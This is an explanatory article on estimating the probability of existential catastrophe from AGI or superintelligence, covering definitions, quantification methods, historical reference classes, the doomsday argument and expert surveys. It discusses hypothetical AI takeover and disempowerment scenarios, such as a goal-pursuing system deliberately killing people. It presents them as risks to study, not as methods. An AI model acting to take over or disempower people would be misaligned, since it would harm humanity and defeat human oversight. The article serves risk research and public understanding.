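# Quantifying existential risk from hypothetical AGI or superintelligence

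## What is being estimated and why it is hard

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that general or superhuman AI will destroy humanity or permanently take away its power over its own future. People who study the subject, and some who build the systems, estimate the probability of such a catastrophe. This estimate is colloquially called p(doom), and people often state it without defining existential catastrophe or giving a date. Estimates range from almost zero to almost one.

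Some of that spread comes from disagreement about machines and institutions, and some comes from people answering different questions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who spoke in 2023 of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who gave a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The two men may not have been estimating the same thing. A civilisation can recover from a catastrophe, and neither quotation includes a time frame.

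### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all of it. Writers draw the line for AGI in different places. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities, using tests adapted from the ones psychologists give people, and counts 100% as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory a conspicuous gap. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that researchers at Google DeepMind instead compare AI with people skilled at each task. An AI that outperforms half of them across a wide range of non-physical tasks is "competent AGI", one that outperforms 90% is "expert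 AGI", and one that outperforms everyone is superintelligent.

Whether AGI exists can depend entirely on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) tests the claim that AGI has arrived against the psychological definition, which requires parity across all areas. The claim fails for the systems of 2025, which were very good in knowledge-heavy areas but very poor in some basic ones.

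Some of what was hypothetical has since happened. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified the proof's 17 million lines by computer a day later. Whether such models amount to AGI is still disputed. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived" about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

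An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to recover or steer its own future. This definition is based on one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which, according to *Extinction of the human species*, covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives two reasons not to define existential catastrophe simply as human extinction. That definition is too broad, because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only early extinction can count. It is also too narrow, because it excludes outcomes that leave people alive but that most people who worry about extinction also worry about, such as a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to rule the whole world for ever, or a war whose survivors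 never rebuild a technological civilisation. A broader definition, however, can make a catastrophe hard to identify. If it means an event that actually destroys most of the future's value, Greaves points out, someone living just after an AI-assisted takeover could not be certain that one had occurred, since the regime might still fall.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. Disempowerment is the loss of people's real influence over what happens to them. It can happen while they are alive and materially comfortable, and it becomes existential only when they have no realistic way to regain that influence.

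### Four choices behind a stated probability

One person can give very different probabilities depending on which outcome is being estimated. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out the guesses that Christiano, a researcher on making AI systems do what people intend, published in 2023. He gave a 22% probability to an AI takeover. He gave 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, made up of 11% from a takeover and 9% from other causes such as more destructive war. He gave 46% to humanity having irreversibly "messed up" its future within the same ten years. A journalist could report any of these figures as Christiano's p(doom).

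Forecasting studies often use a milder outcome, a global catastrophe, in which more than 10% of people die within five years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also sets its threshold for a catastrophe at about 10% of the world's population, but it counts everyone affected, not only those killed, and assumes that recovery remains possible. Sudden extinction would meet the forecasting studies' definition, but permanent disempowerment might kill nobody, so a forecaster can without contradiction rate disempowerment as either more or less likely than 10% of people dying.

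An estimate of the risk also depends on the period it covers. If the chance of catastrophe were a constant 0.2% a year, it would come to 1% over five years and about 18% over a century. A constant rate is a crude assumption for a technology that changes every few months, but it shows roughly how much the time horizon matters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about the next five years. Christiano's estimate covers a period that starts when powerful AI arrives, whenever that is, and many people give no date.

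The third choice is whether to assume that AGI gets built. Leaving aside routes to disaster that do not need AGI, the two versions are related by

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI is built) × P(catastrophe, given that AGI is built).

Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this century, and a 20% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, should put the risk at 10% for the century and at 20% if asked to assume AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely can give a tiny figure for the century and still agree with the 20%. In one 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that they were assuming AI that outperforms humans at all tasks.

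Finally, an estimate depends on whether it assumes people will keep trying to prevent the outcome. Christiano put the chance that AI systems built by humans take over at 15%, given the precautions he expected, and at around 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it. He also doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent condition, since a company that wants a working product will fix some dangerous faults anyway. A small change in survey wording can add such a condition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll at Harvard University that reused a question about extinction or severe disempowerment but added, in parentheses, that the AI was "unimpeded". AI researchers had given a median answer of 5% to the original question, while the median in the Harvard poll before the event was between 40% and 60%. The pollsters list the added word as one of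 several likely reasons for the difference, and the self-selected audience is another, so the effect of the word alone is unknown.

### Risk, severity and two kinds of probability

"Risk" has two common meanings. In ordinary speech, the risk of an event is its probability, and a p(doom) is a risk only in this sense. In risk analysis, risk is usually the probability multiplied by the severity. If an event that would kill all eight billion people has a 1% chance of happening and one that would kill 800 million has a 10% chance, the second is ten times as likely, but the expected deaths are 80 million for each. Anyone who also counts the loss of all future generations will rank the first risk far above the second.

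"Probability" also has two meanings, which Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) set out in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of how researchers arrive at such numbers. A frequentist probability is based on how often something has happened in repeated cases. A subjective, or Bayesian, probability is a degree of belief. Its holder starts from a prior belief, revises it by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in, and should be able to give reasons that others can challenge.

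People with different priors converge when there is plenty of evidence, but when there is little, their estimates depend heavily on where they started. Suppose one person starts with a 1% probability that AI will cause a catastrophe and another with 50%, and both then see evidence that is twice as likely if it will as if it won't. If both reason correctly, the first moves to about 2% and the second to about 67%, so their estimates still differ by a factor of more than thirty.

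In *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps speakers' arguments, two speakers hold that a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and known mechanisms, so any number for AI doom is invalid. The objection succeeds against estimates presented as frequencies, since no frequency exists. It is weaker against degrees of belief, which people have and act on whether or not they write them down. But it does show that a precise-looking figure may have little evidence behind it. Christiano has said that his percentages should be treated as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% on another.

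### Sources of the difficulty

There are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. The astronomer Carl Sagan observed that claims about the apocalypse cannot be verified by experiment, "at least not more than once". The historical record is also biased, because an extinct species could not compile one, so our survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Estimators also cannot simply scale up from smaller disasters. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people live all over the planet in very different circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to explain both how the disaster would start and why intervention, adaptation and survival would fail everywhere.

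AGI and superintelligence do not exist yet, or exist only in part. Experiments on present models can show that a particular kind of failure happens. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that such experiments do not establish a probability of extinction, because every later step (the harm spreading, safeguards failing, recovery failing) needs its own evidence. They describe the danger as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, but they concede that neither quantity has an agreed unit and decline to give a number.

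Causes also interact. Global catastrophes tend to combine a triggering event, a breakdown that spreads the damage worldwide, and a failure to limit it. Beard and colleagues note that most studies nevertheless treat each threat separately. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes two broad forms the interaction can take for AI, which she frames as rival hypotheses. Decisive risk is the risk of a single large, abrupt event, typically caused by a very powerful AI. Accumulative risk is the risk that many smaller AI-caused disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

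Finally, an estimate can change the risk it describes. If a high estimate prompts governments to prevent the catastrophe, it will look wrong afterwards. Climate scientists handle this by giving a separate forecast for each emissions path. Beard and colleagues settle for a "business as usual" assumption, under which people keep working to reduce a risk about as hard as they did when it was estimated. They suspect that this usually overstates the danger, because it leaves out future technical and political remedies, but they allow that economic growth may make global systems more fragile.

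### What Beard, Rowe and Fox found

In 2013 Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel complained that no existing estimate of the risk of human extinction used a rigorous method. They assessed seven candidate methods, ranging from asking people to heavy computation over possible worlds, and recommended combining them. In one of the seven, evidential reasoning, an assessor states how far each piece of evidence supports survival and how far it supports extinction, and the two figures need not add up to 100%. For instance, human adaptability might count 30% towards surviving the next thousand years and 10% against, with the other 60% assigned to neither.

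Beard and colleagues surveyed the same problem more widely, collecting 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard, including asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and AI. They sorted the methods into four families. Analytical approaches use almost no evidence. The best known is the doomsday argument, an estimate of how long humanity will last based on the assumption that people alive today occupy no special place in human history. Modelling approaches extrapolate from historical data, map the combinations of failures that would lead to disaster (a fault tree), link causes through conditional probabilities (a Bayesian network), or adapt large scientific models such as climate models. Subjective approaches collect opinions, individually or by survey. Structured approaches also start from opinions, but weight them by past accuracy, improve them through training and discussion,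 or have people trade on them in a market.

They rated each method on four criteria: rigour (how well it uses the limited evidence), uncertainty (how well it copes with and reports what nobody knows), accessibility (whether a small research group can carry it out), and utility (whether the results help people set policy and communicate).

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
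|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
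| Weighted opinion | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced elicitation | High/medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

An asterisk marks a rating that Beard and colleagues were less sure of. All the ratings are informal judgements, as they acknowledge. Every method scores low or very low on at least one criterion.

Of the 66 sources behind the claims, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. Researchers had by then drawn a fault tree for AI, which is a diagram of how failures combine, but using it requires probabilities, and no record of AI failures could provide them.

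Expert opinion can be useful evidence, and other sciences use it with success. Hard data do not guarantee agreement either. Two teams applied the same simple model to the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, and their figures differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Beard and colleagues were troubled by how carelessly many studies gathered opinions. Studies of AI risk usually relied on a plain survey, often filled in at a conference, where respondents influence one another. Few individual estimators had taken the training that teaches most people, within hours, to judge their own uncertainty reliably.

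The same survey answers can also yield two quite different "expert views", depending on whether analysts take the median before or after multiplying each person's probabilities. Suppose three people put the chance that superintelligence arrives at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance of extinction if it does at 10%, 50% and 90% respectively. Both medians are 50%, and multiplying them gives 25%. But the three people's own overall probabilities of extinction from superintelligence are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

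The review's main recommendation for AI was more structured elicitation, in particular the Delphi technique. Experts answer in rounds, a facilitator circulates anonymous summaries of the answers and reasons, experts with outlying answers must defend them, and everyone may revise. Nobody had used this technique to quantify existential risk when the review appeared, but the 272-expert study of 2026 did. A good interviewer can matter as much as the procedure. When the researcher David Manheim asked infectious-disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to dismiss the idea. He then asked for a fundamental reason why it could not happen and what properties such a disease would need, and most gave usable answers that broadly agreed. Only one still thought it impossible, and explained that public health services would always respond well enough.

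Tonn and Stiefel had recommended that a panel see the results of every method before giving an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues disagreed on this point because they feared it would blend different perspectives into one and lose what each had to offer.

### Baum's reply

Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), answered the review in the same year. His first point, in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, is that nobody can study the probability of an existential catastrophe apart from severity, because severity is part of the definition. An event counts only if the harm passes some threshold, which for Beard and colleagues was the collapse of civilisation. Baum therefore splits the probability in two:

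P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that the initial event happens, such as a nuclear war. P₂ is the probability that the event, once it has happened, does enough harm to cross the threshold. If nuclear war had a 10% chance of happening and a 5% chance of ending civilisation once it began, the overall probability would be 0.5%. Estimating P₂ means studying how survivors cope afterwards, which is a different kind of research from studying how wars start. Most of the studies in the review had not done this, so Baum argues that they had not quantified existential catastrophe as the review itself defined it.

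The criticism also applies to AI, where much more of the argument concerns whether a system might escape control than what people could still do afterward. The formula fits decisive risk fairly well but fits accumulative risk badly, since a slow erosion may have no initial event to assign P₁ to. Baum also names as complications catastrophes that unfold at different speeds and several catastrophes happening at once.

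Baum also found that methods rated highly on rigour, uncertainty and utility were rated poorly on accessibility, and vice versa, so easier methods give poorer results. He adds that producing a number is worth the effort only when it would change a decision, and that decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure.

In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease, but argued that researchers could readily improve on both because so much existing work falls short of what its own method allows. They also held that the context of an estimate affects which kinds of claim are appropriate. Finally, they were concerned that the word "catastrophe" can be used either to describe an event or to judge it. Two people might agree on every detail of a future in which machines run the economy and the state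 while humans live long, pleasant lives, but disagree about whether to count it in their p(doom).

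## History and analogies as a guide

Forecasters often begin with a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. If 3 of the last 100 rockets of one design exploded at launch, the base rate for the next one is 3%. Those 100 launches are called the reference class.

The same rocket also belongs to other classes, such as all rockets from that company or all rockets launched in winter, and these may have different failure rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), which quotes Hans Reichenbach's 1949 description of it, argues that it is not really a problem, because the right way to divide up the world depends on one's goals. That is reassuring for rockets, because most sensible classes will give similar rates, but the classes that people have proposed for superhuman AI give extinction rates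 that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

### The bound on natural extinction

Base rates are most useful for natural causes of extinction, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, because people have faced them for as long as there have been people. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, ask how high the yearly risk could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. They assume a constant yearly rate μ, so that

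P(surviving t years) = e^(−μt).

If the risk of human extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century.

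This method covers every natural hazard at once, including undiscovered ones. Other records are consistent with it. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species has an extinction risk of at most about 1.8 in a million a year, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres may happen every 17,000 years, but communities in South Africa thrived before and after the most severe eruption of the past two million years.

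### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Nobody can look back on a history in which humanity died out. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argues that long survival therefore gives a false sense of security. Even if some disaster sterilised a typical cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years, any observers would still be on a planet that had been lucky so far. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concludes that estimates based on the historical record systematically understate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers.

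Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the bias by using the date of Earth's formation. If sterilising disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, before disaster reached their region. Earth formed late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which implies that such disasters strike a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their bounds for the same bias. They assumed that early humans had to take some further step, such as inventing language or science, before they could study their past. If the extinction rate were high, the few lineages that took this step would mostly have done so quickly, and so would have a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence of a low rate. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of two. The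 bounds fail only if the step was almost certain to take nearly 200,000 years. They find this implausible because some groups in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that estimates of catastrophe rates from the historical record need no correction for the fact that we survived to make them. Thomas finds that two effects cancel out. Among the histories that life survives, the record tends to show fewer dangerous events than the true rate would produce, but survival itself is evidence that the true rate is low. The observed frequency is therefore a fair estimate. Survivors differ from someone who fishes with a net with six-inch holes, who learns nothing about small fish from catching only big ones. The size of the holes normally has nothing to do with which fish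 are in the pond, whereas life is much more likely to have lasted this long if catastrophes are rare.

For natural extinction, the dispute makes little practical difference, because the risk comes out very low even with a correction.

### New technologies and near misses

The natural bound applies only to hazards that have stayed constant or declined. Humanity's survival through two hundred thousand years without superintelligence cannot be used to estimate the risk once it exists.

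Natural history can sometimes put a bound on the risk from a technology, if the same process also occurs in nature. Some people feared that particle accelerators might create a black hole or some other object that would destroy the Earth. According to a safety report that Tegmark and Bostrom cite, natural events such as cosmic-ray collisions would trigger these disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would. They therefore put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. Their list of cosmic hazards also includes "a hostile space-colonizing robot race", so their bound covers machines arriving from space. It does not cover machines that people build, because no natural process has repeatedly produced superintelligence on Earth and left the planet unharmed.

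The record for nuclear weapons covers only about 80 years, and an event with a 0.4% chance of happening each year would be absent from a record that short nearly three times out of four. The risk analyst Gordon Woo, whose work Beard and colleagues discuss, recommends also studying near misses and asking how they might have turned out. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most conservative upper bound on the annual risk from natural causes.

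Near misses add data, but someone has to judge how near each one was. Kennedy's odds and the assumption of one in a thousand were both opinions. Martin Hellman estimated the risk of a nuclear war from a similar crisis by multiplying the probabilities of four successive events. Beard and colleagues remark that he openly selected his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist.

*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* applies observer selection to nuclear war, arguing that if many worlds exist, the absence of a global nuclear catastrophe in ours does not show that the risk was low. Thomas's reasoning counts against this, since a person is more likely to be in a world without a catastrophe if the risk is low. The argument is also weakened by the fact that many nuclear wars would leave people alive to record them.

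### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff looked for classes of past events that the arrival of superhuman AGI might belong to. For each class, he estimated the probability of human extinction, the share of human resources that AI would control (which he calls takeover), or both. The table gives his weighted averages for the first fifty years.

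| Reference class | Extinction | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| Defects in cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | – |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Other claimed threats to human survival | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and companies | – | 20% |

The species class is the most familiar analogy, in which AI might do to people what people did to other animals. About half the species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and the other seven have caused no extinctions that Freitas-Groff knows of. Dividing that half by eight gives 6.25%, while dividing it by all 450 species of primate gives about 0.1%. He also gave equal weight to two assumptions about how quickly AI would act, one based on the pace of a biological species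 and a much faster one based on computing power.

No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the rate for inventions comes from a formula. He starts from a standard prior for an unknown rate (the Jeffreys prior), and after n threatening inventions with no extinction, the estimate for the next is

0.5 / (n + 1).

With nine earlier threats, this gives 5%. A different standard prior, which treats every possible rate as equally likely, would give 1 in 11, or about 9%. Nine cases are too few to establish the rate. If each threat had a 40% chance of ending humanity, there would still be about a 1% chance of surviving all nine. Freitas-Groff regards his figure as more of an upper limit because it ignores all other evidence, such as how long humanity has lasted.

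He finds the record of AI systems almost useless for estimating the risk of extinction. Few incidents had killed anyone, and none of the curves he used to extrapolate from them to eight billion deaths passed a goodness-of-fit test. The class of other claimed threats is mainly hazards such as asteroids, supernovas and biological attacks. He thinks an estimate based on this class is probably too low for AGI, because killing everyone by accident is hard, and a system pursuing a goal might do it on purpose.

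The takeover column mixes different measures. For inventions, it is the chance that one transforms the world; for governments and companies, it is an average of measures such as spending and assets; and for AI, it is a forecast of how much of the economy machines could automate. A high figure does not mean people lose control, since they might still decide what the AI does. Freitas-Groff expects the existential risk, including disempowerment, to be between the figures for extinction and takeover.

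To combine the classes, he gives the most weight to species, then to other claimed threats, and much less to the rest. The weighted arithmetic mean for extinction is 3.75%. The geometric mean, which averages the odds on a logarithmic scale and so gives tiny estimates much more influence, is 0.03%. For takeover, the arithmetic mean is 16% and the geometric mean is 26%. He therefore puts the average prior for extinction by 2070 at roughly 0.03% to 4%, and thinks different choices could put it anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

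The species class accounts for most of the higher figure, the arithmetic mean of 3.75%. Freitas-Groff's published averages imply that this class has slightly more than half the total weight. Removing it while keeping the other weights in the same proportions lowers the mean by a factor of nine, to about 0.4%. If all five extinction classes had equal weight, removing species would lower the mean only from 2.6% to 1.6%. The effect of removing the class therefore depends on the weights, which Freitas-Groff set partly by intuition. The choice between the two kinds of mean matters even more, changing the answer by a factor of more than a hundred.

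Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that it at least shows which comparison an estimate depends on. Only the effect of humans on megafauna gives an extinction rate of 50% or more, so anyone who thinks doom is likely on historical grounds relies heavily on that case. Even in that case, people apparently killed off 62–80% of the megafauna on continents they reached suddenly (Australia and the Americas), but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia.

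A reader of the online version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* suggested that other human species, which competed with *Homo sapiens* for similar resources, were a closer analogy. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and thought that perhaps one species in about 18, the Neanderthals, had died out because of ours. That would be about 6%, close to his average for species, but he considered the evidence too unclear to include.

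### The doomsday argument

One controversial argument uses only our position in human history. *Forecast for the Next Eon* illustrates it with two identical-looking urns, one containing ten numbered balls and the other a million. If you draw number 7 from one of them, that draw is 100,000 times as likely from the small urn, so the probability that you picked the small urn rises from 50% to 99.999%. The argument treats people, in order of birth, like the numbered balls. Around 50 billion people have been born so far, and being this early is more likely if few people will ever live. If the total is N, the chance of having any particular place in the order is 1/N, so the argument multiplies the prior probability of each possible total by 1/N.

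The astrophysicist Richard Gott used time instead of births. As *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* recounts, he took humanity's age as 200,000 years and concluded with 95% confidence that humanity will last between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more. *Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson, 2016) estimates the risk of global catastrophe at 0.2% a year.

A common reply is that a person is more likely to exist in a world with more people. This multiplies the probability of each total N by N, which exactly cancels the argument's factor of 1/N. Simpson claims that his version is immune to this reply. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, also defend the factor of 1/N, but they describe its effect as mild and note that strong prior information can outweigh it. They add that the argument works equally well for *Homo sapiens* or the whole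 genus *Homo*, and that broader classes give more optimistic forecasts. The argument uses no information about AI, so it would have given nearly the same answer before anyone had built a computer.

### Whether any comparison is close enough

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) holds that there are no precedents or even close analogies from which to estimate the risk. Partly for this reason, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such estimates as a basis for policy. Each of Freitas-Groff's classes differs from AGI in an important way. Nobody designed the species that drove others extinct, earlier inventions had no goals, and companies are made of people. One commenter worried that Freitas-Groff's modest figures would create a false sense of security, because a superintelligence might threaten all carbon-based life, for instance by removing oxygen from the air to stop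 its machinery from corroding.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a 2026 essay, pairs thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong with similar events from history. Such events can show that a kind of failure is possible, but they can't show how often it happens without a count of the times when things went well.

Freitas-Groff defends base rates by citing research by Daniel Kahneman, Philip Tetlock and others, which found that good forecasters tend to start with a base rate and then adjust it. That research covers questions whose answers eventually became known, often with many comparable cases, so it offers only limited support for a forecast about superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has complained that people use this "outside view" to shut down discussion. Freitas-Groff agrees that a base rate should be only the start of the discussion.

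Even a weak prior is useful, however, because it shows how strong the other evidence must be. To reach even odds, someone who starts at 4% needs evidence that is 24 times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't, while someone who starts at 0.03% needs evidence about 3,300 times as likely. Beard and colleagues think even the doomsday argument might be useful for setting a prior. Freitas-Groff treated his own prior as a starting point, and told readers that his final probabilities were all higher than the ones in his paper.

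## Surveys of experts and of AI models

Because history leaves the probability so uncertain, researchers also ask experts what they think. They have done so since at least the early 1970s, when the British computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 colleagues in Britain and the United States. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

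Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe Michie's poll and report their own from 2012–13. They invited four groups to take part. The poll asked people to assume that machines would one day "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to existential catastrophe.

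| Group | Invited | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |

The mean for all 170 respondents was 18%. But the first two groups, who had been to conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, had the highest response rates and gave the highest figures. Weighting each group by the number of people invited, instead of the number who replied, would lower the mean to about 12%.

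### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has since run much larger surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the group collected answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal), which was everyone whose contact details it could find. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the group offered respondents about $50. About 15% took part. The FAQ lists the results of the 2024 survey as "coming soon", so the 2023 answers are the latest available, and they predate most of what AI can do today.

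AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of its main question. The general version asked how likely "future AI advances" were to wipe out humanity or cause "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

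Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 people who answered the general version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. The control version had a median of 10%. The hundred-year version had a median of 5% and, according to Grey and Segerie, a mean of 14.4%. Every respondent was also asked separately about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", and the median was again 5%.

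About 85% of the people invited did not respond, so the figures could be too high if worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts has good evidence against this from respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey out of fear of extinction, and their median estimate was also 5%. Few sceptics can have quit partway, since 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey.

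Some sceptics declined to take part, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who had read the questions. He objected, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. A very small informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that perhaps one non-respondent in ten stayed away because of such opinions, though the group thinks this unlikely. If the poll is right, all of those people would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents think like the people who replied (an assumption nobody can check), then the median for everyone invited would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

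Dietterich's complaint is also about framing. Comparing the three versions cannot show whether asking about extinction makes it seem like a serious possibility, because all three mention extinction. A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes to a range of issues. Karanam, a member of the team, summarized the results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered the title question with "Our survey suggests not". AI Impacts points out that this survey had a response rate of only 4%. The two results are also compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked and still worry more about something else.

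Newer surveys have asked about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in early November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This result can't be converted into a probability, because one researcher may want a pause over a 2% risk while another who puts the risk at 50% may think a pause would fail.

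*Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes a survey in which the Institute for Security and Technology asked national security professionals to compare the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe with a threshold of their own. For 61%, the probability was at or above the level they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. This kind of question is closer to a real decision, but two people can give the same answer with very different probabilities in mind.

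### What a median of 5% means

The median answer to the control version of the AI Impacts question was twice as high as the median for the general version. It should have been lower, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. No individual was inconsistent, because each person saw only one version. But the versions were assigned at random, which makes the groups comparable, so the wording probably had some effect.

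The effect may look so large because many people choose round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so a median tends to jump from one to the next. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The 51.4% must come from the control version, since no other question had a median as high as 10%. If two in every hundred people who answered that version had written 5% instead of 10%, its median would also have fallen below 10%.

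Respondents may also write a small whole number when they mean something far smaller. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who got the usual question. AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001% would naturally write 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that, as far as it knows, the effect has appeared only once, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents. The first reply works for people who already have a tiny number in mind, but less well for people who form one only when asked and take their sense of scale from the examples they are shown.

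It is also unclear what outcome the respondents imagined. AI Impacts included disempowerment to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity, but it suspects that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the probability respondents gave. Headlines tend to omit this distinction, as in Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*.

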